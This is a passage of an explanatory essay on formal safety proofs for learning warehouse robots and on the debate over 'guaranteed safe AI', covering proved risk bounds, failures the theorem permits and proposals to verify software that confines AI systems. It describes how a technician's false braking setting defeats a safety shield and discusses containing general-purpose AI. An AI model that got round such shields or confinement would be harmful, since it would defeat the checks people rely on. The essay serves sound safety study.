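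Smaller tests can miss very large errors. A train with a true crash risk of one in 10,000 per episode, a thousand times the budget, would have a 30 percent chance of completing 12,000 episodes without a crash. If the claim were true, however, the chance of any crash in that many episodes would be about 0.1 percent, so an engineer who saw one should suspect that a premise is false.

A crash-free record is even less informative when the robot is learning, because its policy changes between runs. A thousand safe runs with last week's policy do not establish a crash rate for today's policy.

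The proved risk does not include the chance that a premise is false. If there is one chance in a thousand that the engineer has misunderstood the sensor's noise, the risk outside the proof may be up to ten thousand times the proved risk. Measuring the sensor better would then improve safety far more than a smaller risk budget would.

### Failures the theorem permits

A robot can satisfy every premise and still fail at its task. Kouskoulas and colleagues worried that a fallback and the main controller could interfere with each other and block progress towards the goal. In a second project, they therefore trained small networks to keep an aircraft close to its route while avoiding other aircraft, and tried to verify the networks directly. A direct proof removes the conflict between two controllers, but it does not guarantee that the aircraft arrives or flies efficiently unless the engineer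 states and proves those properties as well.

A robot can also cause harm that its safety condition does not cover. When the aisle robot brakes at 2 m/s², a box on its platform starts to slide if the coefficient of friction is below about 0.2. The shield may therefore keep the robot from hitting the wall but cause a box to slide off and land at someone's feet. The engineer could add a condition about the load, but this would limit how hard the robot can brake, so it would have to drive more slowly from the start.

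Several robots can learn in the same warehouse without invalidating each other's safety proofs if each proof assumes only a top speed for the others, because the motors limit speed whatever the robots learn. But the guard for fixed obstacles doesn't prevent collisions between moving robots. Suppose two aisle robots are 2 m apart and driving towards each other, each at 2 m/s. Each guard treats the other robot as a wall and permits coasting, so they collide half a second later. With passive safety, both would stop in time, but the proof doesn't rule out that they then wait for each other forever.

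Someone can also defeat the shield without changing the proved formula. Suppose a technician sets the braking strength to 4 m/s² to speed up deliveries, but the brakes deliver only 2. At 2 m/s, the guard now lets the robot coast at a gap of as little as 1.5 m, instead of 2 m. If the robot coasts from 1.6 m, it will hit the wall at about 1.3 m/s even with full braking. The model monitor can detect the false value only when the robot brakes. Protecting the settings and the program from changes requires access control and computer security.

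### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this kind of guarantee from robots to advanced AI in general. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose building AI systems with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that shows the AI satisfies the specification in the model. For the aisle robot, the plant is the world model, the safety condition is the specification and KeYmaera X is the verifier.

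In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without them. To show that proofs about learned systems are possible, Tegmark describes a neural network that has learned to add numbers. An automated tool extracts the network's method as Python code, and a verifier proves that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data.

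The example shows that what a network has learned can sometimes be turned into a program people can verify. But addition has an exact definition and doesn't depend on the physical world, so the example doesn't need the premises that are hardest to establish for a robot. The comparison with drugs involves a different kind of evidence, because drug safety figures come largely from clinical trials. Even if none of the 3,000 patients in a trial has a certain side effect, it could still occur in one in 1,000 people.

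Critics doubt that anyone can build the necessary world models. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules that a prover could use, and a prover would also need accurate data about the starting state. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* applies this objection to proposals that depend on detailed models of human biology, and compares what they require to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". It supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety. It also argues that developers who built only verified software instead of generally capable AI could not compete.

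Supporters accept many of these practical limits but draw a different conclusion. They expect attackers to become much more powerful within a decade, which would make strong guarantees more valuable. They also expect AI to become much better at mathematics, which would make proofs easier to produce. The second prediction is already coming true, since AI systems can now write long machine-checked proofs.

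Proofs that took less work would make it easier to verify the prover and the code, and AI might also help to build and test models. But even a better prover cannot establish by reasoning alone how well a particular robot's brakes work, or whether a formula includes every harm that matters. The robot can also fall back on full braking, which is safe in a known set of states. A general-purpose AI lacks this advantage, because switching off an AI that acts through messages and software does not undo a message it has already sent.

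Using proofs more narrowly avoids much of this dispute. Chip designers prove that small parts, such as the division circuits, are correct, and rely on simulation to check the whole chip. Developers could likewise prove properties of the software that confines an AI system, where the specification is precise and the environment to be modeled is a computer. They could use other evidence to assess the AI system's effects on people.
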